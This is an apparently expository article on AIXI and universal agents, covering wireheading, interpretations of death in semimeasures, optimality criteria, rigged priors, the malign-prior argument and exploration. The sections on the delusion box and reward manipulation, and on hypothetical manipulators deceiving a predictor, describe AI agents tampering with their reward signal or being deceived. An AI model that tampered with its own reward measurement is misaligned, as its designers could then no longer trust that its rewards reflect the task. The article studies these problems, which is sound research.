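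They show that an optimal policy exists for every continuous utility function. Continuity means that two histories have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. A discounted sum of bounded rewards is continuous because the distant future has little weight. The button that gives an undiscounted reward of (k − 1)/k when pressed at step k violates continuity. An agent that waits a million steps and then presses it gets almost 1, while one that waits forever gets 0, although their first million steps are identical. No policy is optimal here, because pressing later always gives a higher reward and never pressing gives none.

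### An agent that can alter its own input

A reward is supposed to indicate that the agent has done what its designer wanted, but AIXI maximises the signal itself. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines wireheading as manipulating the measurement of reward, as opposed to exploiting a measurement that works as designed but captures the task badly. A more careful description of the task can fix a badly designed measurement, but wireheading calls for a design in which the agent doesn't control the signal.

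Ring and Orseau argued in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) that an agent like AIXI would alter its reward signal if it could. They imagine a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's sensors. As part of each action, the agent programs the box, which can replace what the world sends with anything the agent likes. LessWrong's wiki credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with an earlier argument that AIXI would take control of its reward channel.

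Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it expects if it leaves an existing box alone. If it programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step, its expected reward is at least P. If it doesn't, its expected reward is at most P · r + (1 − P), even if a world without the box would always pay the maximum. So it uses the box at the latest when

P > 1/(2 − r)

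For r = 0.5 the threshold is 2/3. It drops to 0.5 if honest work also yields an average reward of 0.5 in a world without the box. The argument assumes that the agent has explored enough to become this confident, which AIXI is not guaranteed to do. But once the agent is confident, better induction only makes the tampering more reliable.

Replacing rewards with a utility function is not enough to prevent this. Ring and Orseau consider an agent whose goal is to receive certain observations, whose value halves with each step of delay. If getting them without the box takes ten steps and the box could show them in three, the agent should use the box as soon as P exceeds 1/128. An agent that tries to predict its observations would also use the box, to make them predictable.

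A knowledge-seeking agent, whose utility rises as its observations rule out more hypotheses, has no reason to keep using the box, because the box can only show what the agent itself programmed and reveals nothing more about the world outside. Ring and Orseau conclude that this kind of agent may be the best basis for general AI. But the agent is immune to the box because knowledge is its only goal, which is little help to a designer who wants it to do something else.

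Alex Mennen replies in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012) by looking for a goal about the external world, since AIXI optimises only the input it receives. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard defines utility on the agent's model of the environment. If the model represents the box correctly, the agent can see that using it would change the display but not the world. Hibbard acknowledges in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that this requires an accurate model, but replies that a bad model causes simpler disasters too. For example, an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself.

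Accurate predictions may not be enough, though. The hypotheses in a universal mixture are arbitrary programs, and a program can predict every observation correctly without any identifiable part that represents the quantity the designer cares about. Someone still has to specify how to find that quantity in each program.

### Rewards in a history that breaks off

Because some programs stop printing, the mixture is a semimeasure, with some probability missing. One has to decide whether rewards count if the history later ends before asking what the missing probability means. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), by Leike and Hutter, notes that the original definition for an infinite horizon ignores such rewards. If one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and then zero reward forever, the original agent chooses the second action because only that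 history continues forever.

The Bellman equation, applied step by step, includes every reward the agent receives before the end, so the agent chooses the reward of 1. For ordinary probability measures, the two definitions give the same value. Later work generally uses the step-by-step version.

### Missing probability as a chance of death

If no percept arrives, the agent cannot choose another action. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, therefore interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying at that step. They prove that this is equivalent to an ordinary environment with one extra percept, in which every policy has the same value as before. The extra percept has reward zero, occurs with exactly the missing probability, and repeats forever once it occurs. So an agent that plans with a semimeasure behaves as if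 death were worth zero, even though nobody explicitly chose that value.

Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment has two actions. The safe one always pays 1. The risky one pays 2 with probability 1/2, and otherwise the history ends before the reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking the safe action is worth

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

With the risky action, the agent collects the reward at step t only if it survives t times in a row, which has probability 2^(−t). Always taking it is worth

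2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

so the safe action is better.

If the missing probability is normalised away, as Solomonoff did for prediction, the agent prefers the risky action. The only percept that can follow that action has probability 1/2, and dividing by the total, also 1/2, raises it to 1. The action then gives a reward of 2 at every step, so its value is 2. Normalising merely rescales the forecasts when the data do not depend on what the predictor does, but here the two actions lose different amounts of probability, and the division erases that difference.

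Adding a constant to every reward can also reverse the choice. In an ordinary probability measure this would be harmless, as Leike notes, because every policy would gain the same amount. But a dead agent's reward stays at zero while the others move:

| Rewards (safe, risky) | Value of safe | Value of risky, with death worth 0 | Value of risky, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 2 |
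| 0.5, 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| −2, −1 | −2 | −1/3 | −1 |

Lowering all rewards by 0.5 makes the first two value columns equal, and lowering them further gives the risky action the higher value. Martin and colleagues prove a general version for an agent that knows its environment. If no reward is negative and some action has positive value, the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it at once. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Giving death an explicit percept, with a reward that shifts with the others, removes this effect.

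Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous and that giving it a reasonably safe way to end itself is a hard design problem.

An agent that has to learn about its environment also faces the difficulty that it can never observe its own death. In the normalised version of the perilous environment, the risky action is harmless. Each time the agent takes that action and survives, the odds favouring the harmless version over the perilous one double. After surviving ten such actions, the odds are 1,024 times higher, even if the danger is real. Martin and colleagues prove that these odds never fall. They also show that, in a computable environment, AIXI's estimate of its risk of death along its actual path tends to zero.

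The second result has little bearing on the most reckless agents, because an agent that takes the risky action at every step survives forever with probability zero. It also doesn't cover actions the agent avoids. If an agent never jumps off a cliff, its survival is no evidence about what a jump would do, so it can keep believing that jumping would be fatal.

### Missing probability as ignorance

A program that stops printing may have no further predictions to print, even though the world continues. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, and Wyeth's summary, *AIXI with general utility functions*, calls the death interpretation insufficiently justified. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next.

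Imprecise probability theory represents ignorance by a credal set, which *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) defines as a closed and convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that any mixture of two members is also a member. The credal set for a semimeasure contains every probability measure that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. Each member distributes the missing probability differently over the possible continuations.

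Wyeth and Hutter evaluate a policy using the Choquet integral. For a non-negative utility, this is the area under the curve that shows, for each level b, the probability that the utility is at least b. Suppose the utility is certain to lie between 1 and 2, and the semimeasure assigns probability 1/2 to a utility of 2 and leaves the other half unassigned. The probability of reaching level b is then 1 for levels up to 1, and 1/2 for levels between 1 and 2, so the area is 1.5. This is also the lowest expected utility in the credal set, obtained by putting all the missing probability on a utility of 1.

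The two agree in general for these semimeasures and bounded utilities, so an agent that maximises the Choquet integral prepares for the worst case. Wyeth and Hutter also show that the integral equals an ordinary expectation in which each broken-off history gets the utility of its worst possible continuation. If the lowest possible reward is zero, the worst continuation gives zero reward forever. The integral then equals the step-by-step value under the death interpretation, without assuming that the agent dies.

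In the perilous environment, however, the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation pays 1 at every step. Let V be the value of always taking the risky action. The current step carries half of the remaining weight, so

V = 1/2 · (1/2 · 2 + 1/2 · V) + 1/2 · 1

which gives V = 4/3. The risky action is now better than the safe one. Shifting all possible rewards by a constant shifts both values equally and leaves the choice alone. But if the designer adds a reward of 0 to the list of possible percepts, even one that the environment never produces, V falls to 2/3 and the safe action wins again. The arbitrary element has moved from the zero point of the reward scale to the lowest reward on the list.

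With the Choquet integral, a program can approximate the best attainable value from below if the utility function is non-negative, continuous and lower semicomputable. Under the death interpretation, this can fail when some rewards are negative. But the death interpretation allows goals that no Choquet integral can express, because the designer may assign a broken-off history any utility, including one higher than that of its worst continuation.

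Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism, and suggest that there may be a better-founded way to normalise. An optimist with the same credal set would assume that the missing half always continues with a reward of 2, and so would value the risky action at 2, the same value that normalisation gives.

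## Judging whether the resulting agent is optimal

Once the prior, the rewards and the horizon are fixed, the AIXI formula determines what the agent does, except when actions tie for the highest expected value. The agent is Bayes-optimal by construction, so no other policy has a higher expected value under the same mixture. But Bayes-optimality guarantees little about how well the agent will do in the environment it actually faces. For example, the agent that gives the green lamp a probability of 0.5 and never presses button B is also Bayes-optimal under its own weights.

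No learner can achieve the highest possible value from the first step in every environment. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. In one environment, the left door leads to a reward of 1 forever and the right door to a reward of 0 forever. In another, the rewards are swapped. The agent has no data before it chooses, so either choice is wrong in one of the two environments. A test of optimality for learners has to allow for this. Hutter wrote in 2009 that the main difficulty was finding a notion of optimality that is strong enough to matter and still possible to satisfy, rather than proving AIXI optimal.

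### Pareto optimality

A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) proves that the Bayes-optimal policy has this property for any class. A policy's value under the mixture is the weighted sum of its values in the environments, and all the weights are positive. Another policy that did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one would therefore have a higher sum, which is impossible because the Bayes-optimal policy maximizes that sum.

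Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, counted AIXI's Pareto optimality among the strongest results known for a completely general agent. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, later showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Even a policy that always takes the same action qualifies, so Pareto optimality does not distinguish AIXI from any other agent.

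To see why, suppose that a rival policy does better than a policy π in one environment and at least as well in all others. Then the two policies must choose different actions after some history that both can produce. Consider an environment that replays the percepts of this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the next action is the one π would take, and 0 forever otherwise. In this environment π does better than the rival, which contradicts the assumption. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a first disagreement at the fourth step, π is ahead by 0.9³, or 0.729. The environment is computable even if π is not, because its program needs to contain only one finite history and one action.

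In a small class, Pareto optimality can still rule out some policies. For example, we can add a third lever that pays 0.1 under both hypotheses to the safe lever, which pays 0.6, and the unknown lever, which pays either 1 or 0. Always pulling the third lever is then not Pareto optimal, because always pulling the safe lever earns more under both hypotheses. But it becomes Pareto optimal if we add an environment in which the third lever also pays 0.1 but pulling any other lever ends all rewards forever. The environments look the same until the agent pulls another lever, so a policy that switches in the original environments also switches in the new one and does worse there. The universal class contains environments that make every policy Pareto optimal in this way. Leike later extended the proof to policies that randomise, and noted that the environments it uses have only finitely many hidden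 states, so much smaller classes have the same problem.

### The Legg-Hutter intelligence score

Pareto optimality ignores how likely the different environments are. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that takes this into account. After collecting definitions from several fields, they condensed them into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The corresponding score of a policy π is

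Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν)

where the sum runs over all environments ν in the class, w(ν) is the prior weight, typically 2^(−K(ν)), and V(π, ν) is the value of π in ν from the start.

A policy's Legg-Hutter score is its value under the universal mixture, so AIXI has the highest score by definition. A rival may do better than a balanced Pareto optimal policy in some environments, but its weighted gains cannot exceed its weighted losses. Leike showed that a policy is balanced Pareto optimal if and only if it has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score.

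In June 2026, *From AGI to ASI* still presented AIXI as the upper bound on this score and as the endpoint of a continuum that runs through human-level AI and superintelligence. The bound applies to average reward under the universal prior, so other agents can earn more in particular environments. The paper also points out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with an untrained neural network together with its training procedure. A trained language model should be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same training data. A more specialised algorithm may still outperform AIXI on a particular benchmark.

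No policy scores exactly 0 or 1, because the class contains an environment that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. Scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high, since replacing every reward r with 1 − r turns an agent that minimises reward into one that maximises it. Leike and Hutter also prove that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to the top score, although AIXI itself is not computable. Such a policy can use a table of AIXI's actions for the first k steps, if discounting leaves little weight on later steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, copying the first 90 steps gets within 0.01 of the maximum. This is impractical, since the table would need entries for about 2^90 histories even with only two possible percepts, but it shows that a high score does not require learning.

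The score depends on the prior, and AIXI is certain to have the top score only if the judge uses the same prior as the agent. Return to the agent that gives the unknown lever a probability of 0.2 of being good and has a discount factor of 0.8. It prefers the safe lever, which it values at 0.6, to a trial worth 0.584. A judge who gives the two hypotheses equal weight would value the trial at

0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.8 · 0.6 = 0.74

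so the agent gets 0.6 from this judge, while the best policy gets 0.74.

The gap can be almost as large as the scale allows. Suppose the judge knows a given AIXI's first action. The judge puts a weight of 0.999 on an environment where that action leads to a reward of 0 forever and every other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever, and spreads the remaining 0.001 over all environments as usual. The resulting prior is still universal. Under it, that AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

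### The self-optimising theorem

The third test is whether the agent eventually does as well as someone who knows the environment. A policy is self-optimising in a class of environments if its value converges to the best attainable value in every environment in the class. Hutter proved in 2002 that if a class has a self-optimising policy, the Bayes-optimal policy for a mixture over that class is also self-optimising.

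The proof compares shortfalls. After a given history, a policy's shortfall in an environment is the difference between the best value attainable there and the value the policy gets. Average the shortfalls over all environments, using the agent's current weights. Since the Bayes-optimal policy has the highest value under the mixture, it has the smallest average shortfall. None of the individual shortfalls is negative, so

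(weight of μ) · (shortfall of the Bayes agent in μ) ≤ average shortfall of any other policy

If the current weight of the true environment μ is 0.2 and another policy has an average shortfall of 0.01, the Bayes agent's shortfall in μ is at most 0.01/0.2 = 0.05. If some policy's shortfall tends to zero in every environment, its average shortfall also tends to zero. With probability one, the weight of μ does not tend to zero, so the Bayes agent's shortfall in μ must tend to zero.

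But the theorem depends on the agent's history. Leike calls this dependence a source of great confusion, because the version in Hutter's 2005 book did not make it explicit. The comparison policy must do well after the histories that the Bayes agent produces, but many policies do well only after their own histories, in which they have explored thoroughly. For such a policy, the theorem shows that a Bayesian who took over after the exploration would act almost optimally, but not that the Bayesian would have explored.

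The condition does hold for ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. In these processes, the comparison policy can ignore the past, explore from scratch and then exploit what it finds, because the agent can recover from any earlier mistake. The agent's effective horizon must also grow without limit, so that the share of it spent on a round of exploration shrinks toward zero. This fits the two-lever example, where the agent with quadratic discounting eventually tried the unknown lever and the agent with a fixed discount factor of 0.8 never did.

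The theorem is vacuous for the class of all computable environments, because no policy is self-optimising across that class. The two-door example shows this, since no first choice is right in both environments and neither choice can be undone. Legg classified the environments in which agents of this type learn to behave optimally, and took their variety as further support for calling AIXI superintelligent. That goes too far, because the agent in the theorem uses a mixture over the forgiving class alone. AIXI's mixture also contains environments with traps, and the theorem doesn't rule out that AIXI will avoid a harmless action because it suspects a trap.

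Hutter defended such relative results, arguing that failure at a task no policy can solve should not count as a flaw in AIXI. This argument is reasonable for the two doors, but less convincing when the true environment is easy and the agent fails because of its prior.

### A prior that makes every action equal

Leike and Hutter constructed two universal priors to show how bad the results can be. The first, the indifference prior, makes every policy optimal for an agent with a lifetime of m steps.

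Suppose an agent has two buttons, and the left one always gives a reward of 0.6 while the right one always gives 0. For simplicity, suppose also that the agent is certain of this and lives for two steps. The reference machine is then changed so that every program begins with two extra bits. The machine swaps the buttons at the first step if the first extra bit is 1, and at the second step if the second is 1. Fair coin flips supply the bits, so each button now has an expected reward of 0.3. If the agent presses the left button and receives 0.6, it learns that the first bit was 0 but nothing about the second, so at the second step the buttons again have equal expected rewards.

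The general proof does this to the entire mixture at once. Whatever m actions the agent takes, the random swaps make every sequence of m actions equally likely to reach the original program. The probabilities of the percepts therefore no longer depend on what the agent does, and its behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. With more than two possible actions, the extra symbols rotate the actions instead of swapping them.

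The altered machine is universal, because it runs every original program unchanged after m zeros. In prediction, making the true program m bits longer adds at most m bits to the total excess loss. This bound is useful for a predictor that runs forever, but an agent with a lifetime of m steps reaches the end of its life before the bound limits its losses. The construction fails if the agent lives longer than the machine's designer expected, since the swaps end after step m.

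### A prior that punishes deviation

The second prior, which Leike and Hutter call the dogmatic prior, also works for agents with an infinite lifetime. They prove that for any computable policy π, even a bad one, and any ε > 0, some universal prior makes AIXI follow π for as long as π's expected reward under the original mixture exceeds ε.

The argument relies on a hypothesis that behaves exactly like the original mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates, the reward drops to 0 and stays there. This hypothesis gets a weight of 1/2 and the original mixture gets ε/2, which normalize to 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε).

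Let ε be 0.1. The "punish deviation" hypothesis then has a weight of 1/1.1, or 0.909, and the original mixture has the remaining 0.091. While the agent obeys, both give every percept the same probability, so no observation can shift the weights. Before each action the agent faces the same comparison. Under the punishing hypothesis, deviating is worth 0. Under the original mixture it is worth at most 1, so in total it is worth at most

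0.909 · 0 + 0.091 · 1 = 0.091

The two hypotheses agree on the value of obeying π, so it equals the value the original mixture expects from π, which is more than 0.1 by assumption. Obeying is therefore the only optimal action, and the agent never tries disobeying, the only test that could refute its belief that disobeying leads to a bad outcome.

The distortion makes an ordinary program only −log₂ ε bits longer on the altered machine, rounded up, which is 4 bits for ε = 0.1. If all ordinary programs start with the same four bits, coin flips select one of them with probability 1/16. Even if all of these programs gave a reward of 1 forever after a deviation, the value of deviating would be only 0.0625, which is below ε.

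| ε | Weight of the punishing hypothesis | Most that deviating can be worth | Extra bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 7 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 10 |

In the first row, a single bit of program length is enough to keep an agent on the safe lever forever, because that lever gives a reward of 0.6. For a predictor, the same bit would add at most one bit to the total log loss.

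It follows that for any computable policy, some version of AIXI has almost the same value as that policy in every environment. With a finite lifetime, every deterministic policy is the only optimal one under some universal prior. Since some computable policies score close to the minimum on the Legg-Hutter intelligence scale, some versions of AIXI do too. Under a suitable prior, a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum. In 2009, Hutter expected AIXI to be essentially independent of the reference machine, though he noted that nobody had proved it. The dogmatic prior is a counterexample. Leike concludes that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, and that every remaining optimality result for it is either trivial or dependent on the prior.

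AIXI still learns to predict the results of its own policy. A dogmatic agent on the safe lever predicts perfectly, which is why it is so hard for the agent to detect its own failure.

### Where a bad prior does less damage

One exception is an agent that cares only about the next reward. Suppose its task is to guess the next bit of a computable sequence, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess, and let π be a policy that gets every third bit right. A far-sighted agent with a dogmatic prior expects about 1/3 from obeying π, which is well above 0.1, so it keeps guessing less accurately than chance. The short-sighted agent ignores later rewards. When π prescribes a wrong guess, the expected reward of that guess falls as similar guesses fail, until the agent expects more from the alternative. Hutter's bound for this agent is roughly 2^K wrong guesses on a sequence of complexity K. If the true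 program grows by four bits, the bound becomes about 16 times as large but stays finite.

This exception is of little use outside prediction, since most other tasks require planning ahead.

Ergodic Markov environments are another exception, because no punishment there can last forever. However, a long but finite punishment can have the same effect on an agent whose horizon is bounded. With a discount factor of 0.95, a hundred steps without reward leave only 0.6 percent of the total weight for everything afterwards, so the threat is almost as bad as an eternal one. Under quadratic discounting, the same threat matters less as the agent ages. At step 10,000, the hundred steps carry about 1 percent of the remaining weight, so the agent loses little by testing whether the punishment is real. This is why the self-optimising theorem needs a growing horizon.

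The protection also requires the designer to exclude every environment with a trap from the mixture, and many real environments contain traps. A robot that drives off a cliff, for example, cannot return to its earlier state.

*From AGI to ASI* concedes that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and suggests training an approximate universal agent on as much data from interesting sources as possible. Whether this helps against a dogmatic prior depends on who produced the data. The agent's own record of obedience doesn't help, because the hypothesis that deviation is punished predicts it perfectly. A record of someone else deviating and still being rewarded refutes that hypothesis, but not a variant in which the punishments begin tomorrow, so the designer must still rely on such variants having little weight.

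### The search for a natural machine

Most people respond to these constructions by saying that nobody would choose such a machine. Leike and Hutter agree that both machines should count as unnatural, and hope that their results will guide the search for a natural one. It is hard to define "natural" without simply ruling out the machines whose consequences we dislike.

One could tighten Rathmanner and Hutter's test by requiring short translators in both directions between the machine and an agreed standard. This excludes the indifference prior for long lifetimes, since a lifetime of 1,000 steps adds 1,000 bits. It is much less effective against the dogmatic prior. With ε at 0.1, the translator in one direction takes four bits. In the other direction, its length is the sum of the complexities of the standard machine, the favoured policy π and ε, plus a constant. A policy such as "always press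 A" has a very short program, so a dogma in its favour passes easily, and the requirement mainly excludes dogmas that are complicated to describe.

Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to do without an agreed standard, starting from the idea that unnatural machines should be hard for other machines to emulate. The paper considers a random walk among universal machines. The probability of moving from one machine to another depends on how short a program the first needs to emulate the second. Coin flips produce a 3-bit program, for instance, with probability 1/8. If the walk had a stationary distribution, meaning probabilities for the machines that stay the same after each move, those probabilities would measure how natural each machine is. Averaging over the machines with these weights would then give every string a probability that didn't depend on any particular machine.

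But Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists on the set of all universal machines. The reason has a physical interpretation, which Müller thinks suggests that every other attempt to remove the dependence completely must also fail. Restricting the walk to a subclass of machines can remove part of the dependence. Someone then has to choose the subclass, though that choice may be easier to defend than the choice of a single machine. Hutter had suggested the similar compromise of listing desirable properties and checking whether any machine has them all.

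For the time being, a designer has to judge a reference machine by the hypotheses it favours.

### Could simple hypotheses contain manipulators?

The dogmatic prior needs a machine that someone rigged on purpose. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that something similar may happen on a perfectly ordinary machine, because some of the simplest hypotheses may contain intelligent beings who want to influence whoever uses the prior. The most widely read version is Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, which adds examples and replies to critics. The argument has five premises:

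1. Some short programs simulate entire universes that have simple laws and last long enough for intelligent life to develop. The universal prior counts only the length of a program, so the enormous amount of computation costs nothing.
2. Some of the beings in these universes realise that others, elsewhere, make decisions with the universal prior, and they care about the outcome of those decisions.
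3. They can write symbols in some conspicuous place in their own universe. "Simulate this universe and print what is written in that place" is then a fairly short program, and its forecasts are whatever they choose to write.
4. They can work out which streams of data guide important decisions elsewhere. They copy such a stream correctly for a long time and change it at the decisive moment.
5. Taken together, the programs of this kind have at least as much weight as the honest hypothesis about the data.

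The argument depends most on the last premise. A detour through another universe could be simpler than the truth, though this seems absurd at first, because the honest hypothesis has to specify more than the laws of physics. It also has to specify where in the universe the data come from, such as which camera and what starting time. The manipulators need to consider only the streams that someone uses for important decisions, and there may be far fewer of these.

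Some invented numbers show how the comparison works. Suppose the laws of physics take 200 bits and locating the camera takes another 300, so the honest hypothesis has a weight of 2^(−500). Suppose the manipulators' universe takes 250 bits, the place where they write takes 50, and choosing one of a billion important streams takes 30. Their hypothesis then has a weight of 2^(−330), so it outweighs the honest one by a factor of 2^170 and dominates the forecast. If locating the camera took only 100 bits, the honest hypothesis would outweigh theirs by a factor of 2^30. The fifth premise is a guess, because no one has measured these program lengths.

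The argument is compatible with the theorems about prediction. In this example, if the data are deterministic, someone who always guesses the more probable bit makes at most 500 wrong guesses, and every manipulator who lies about a bit drops out of the mixture immediately. But the bound does not restrict when the wrong guesses occur. The manipulators would lie when a mistake does the most damage, and an agent may not be able to undo that damage.

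Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, attributes the manipulators' advantage to Solomonoff induction's lack of bias towards data that some predictor is processing. It lacks this bias because it does not model itself as a program running on a computer in the world. Yet we know that anything that draws conclusions about our universe is part of it. The manipulators can use this fact to narrow down their targets, while the honest hypothesis has to specify its location in full. Wyeth now gives the argument some credence for this reason, but still has many reservations about whether it works.

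In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi (2024) doubts that the problem has much to do with Solomonoff induction. He argues more generally that any kind of predictor could conclude that its data probably come from a simulation run by someone with an interest in its answers. If this is right, choosing a different prior over programs will not remove the problem, but the problem is also less of an objection to the universal prior in particular.

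Critics have attacked several of the other premises. The manipulators would have to guess which reference machine their targets use, since a place that is easy to describe on one machine may take many bits on another. Different groups would also compete to produce different forecasts, and some might prefer the truth, so their combined influence is unclear. Nobody has turned the argument into a theorem. A commenter on Wyeth's post suspects that one of the steps would fail if someone tried, because the formalism that the argument targets has otherwise proved very robust.

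The same commenter points out that Solomonoff induction cannot run in our universe. Any real system would use an approximation, which may or may not have the same weakness. A limit on running time would exclude programs that simulate a whole universe to read one message in it. But the honest hypothesis, as formulated in the argument, also simulates a whole universe to read one camera. A time limit strict enough to exclude the manipulators would probably exclude that hypothesis too, and the predictor would have to rely on descriptions of its data that take less computation.

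## Exploring enough and avoiding irreversible mistakes

In the two-door example, one door leads to heaven, where the reward is 1 forever, and the other leads to hell, where it is 0 forever. Suppose the agent opens the left door with probability p. Over the next m steps, someone who knows the environment collects a total reward of m. On average, the agent collects (1 − p)m less than this if heaven is on the left, and pm less if it is on the right. Whatever p is, one of these losses is at least m/2.

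A passive decision-maker can't lose this much. If the true law has a weight of 1/2 and a rival who knows it would lose nothing, Hutter's bound limits the total excess loss to 2 ln 2, about 1.4, however long the sequence. The agent at the doors learns just as fast, since its first percept reveals which environment it is in and its forecasts are perfect from then on. But by then no action can use the information. An agent that acts therefore cannot have a loss bound that depends only on the weight of the true environment. With a million levers the loss was large but finite, whereas here it grows for as long as the agent runs. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) accordingly takes it as given that the worst-case loss in a general class is proportional to the number of steps.

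The usual response is to stop charging the agent for opportunities it has already lost.

### Optimal from here on

The agent's shortfall, as before, compares its value only with the best value still attainable after its current history. An asymptotically optimal agent has a shortfall that vanishes in every environment of the class, in one of three senses:

- Strong asymptotic optimality: the shortfall tends to zero with probability one.
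- Weak asymptotic optimality: the average of the shortfalls at all steps so far tends to zero with probability one.
- Asymptotic optimality in mean: the expected shortfall at step t tends to zero as t grows.

Suppose one button always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0, and an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 presses the wrong one at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Its shortfall is at least 0.1 at each of those steps, so it is neither strongly optimal nor optimal in mean. It is weakly optimal, because the mistakes become so rare that its average shortfall over time tends to zero.

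Now suppose the agent presses the wrong button at step t with probability 1/t, independently at each step. With probability one, it still makes infinitely many mistakes. Yet it is strongly optimal, because a policy's value averages over the agent's future random choices, and a mistake with probability 1/t hardly lowers that average when t is large.

An agent can also be optimal in mean without being weakly optimal. Suppose time is divided into blocks, each twice as long as the one before, and the agent presses the wrong button throughout block n with probability 1/n. The probability that step t falls in a bad block tends to zero as t grows. But there will be infinitely many bad blocks, and by the end of each one the agent has spent about half its time so far pressing the wrong button.

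### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010, for AIXI and for every other Bayesian agent with a fixed prior. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), the key idea of the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, illustrate this with two actions. Action A always pays 0.5. Action B pays 0 until some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent gives a probability of 1/2 to the hypothesis that B never starts paying, and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each starting step i = 0, 1, 2, and so on. Its discount factor is 0.9. At step 0 the chance that B already pays is 1/4, so trying it is worth

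0.25 · 1 + 0.75 · 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.5875

and the agent explores. Suppose it also tries B at step 100 and gets nothing. This refutes every starting step up to 100, and the probability that B will never pay rises to 102/103. Another trial is then worth at most

102/103 · 0.9 · 0.5 + 1/103 · 1 = 0.455

which is less than 0.5. Pressing A reveals nothing about B, so the agent faces the same comparison at every later step and never tries B again. If B starts paying at step 1,000, the agent has a shortfall of 0.5 from then on. By the same calculation, any failed trial after step 8 is the last.

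Unlike the dogmatic prior, this agent's prior isn't rigged. Its weights sum to at most one, so the total weight of the hypotheses in which something good first appears after step n shrinks towards zero as n grows. But with geometric discounting, the reward given up for a trial does not shrink.

AIXI's tendency to stop exploring can be seen as a merit. *From AGI to ASI* describes AIXI as solving the trade-off between exploration and exploitation implicitly, because it explores when it expects the information to be useful and stops when it is certain enough, whereas an agent with a novelty bonus keeps collecting useless surprises. This is accurate. An agent that maximises expected reward under a fixed prior should stop exploring at some point, but stopping also makes it do badly forever in some environments.

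### The strong test and deterministic policies

Lattimore and Hutter proved that if the discount weights are computable, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments. For example, suppose pressing "up" pays 0.5, pressing "down" pays 0, and γ is 0.9. Each time a policy presses "down", it falls short of the optimal value by at least 0.05, so a strongly optimal policy must stop pressing it after some step T. A second environment is the same up to step T but pays 1 for every later press of "down". The policy receives the same percepts in both environments, so it never presses "down" after step T in the second either, and falls short of the optimal value there by 0.5. With other discount weights, a single press of "down" may reduce the value very little, so the general proof uses unbroken runs of "down" that cover a quarter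 of the remaining weight.

This proof does not apply to a policy that randomises. Such a policy can press down with ever smaller probability and still do so infinitely often, so it would discover the change.

Lattimore and Hutter add two negative results for deterministic policies. First, a computable one fails even the weak test, because an environment can calculate the policy's next action and give a reward of 1 only for a different action. Second, although a growing horizon helped the agent explore in forgiving environments, no deterministic policy passes the weak test in the class of all computable environments under quadratic discounting, where the horizon grows as fast as the agent's age. An environment can hide a prize that requires pressing down at every step from some step t to step 2t. An agent with such a long horizon would want the prize, but if it keeps trying for one where there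 is none, the attempts take up a fixed share of its life and its average shortfall never vanishes.

### Agents that keep exploring

The simplest remedy, taking a random action at step t with probability 1/t, is too weak for this class. If a door opens only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the expected number of times the agent explores while the door is open is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 over its infinite life, so it may well never go through. The expected number of times it explores twice in a row is only 1, so it may also miss a prize that requires two unusual actions in succession.

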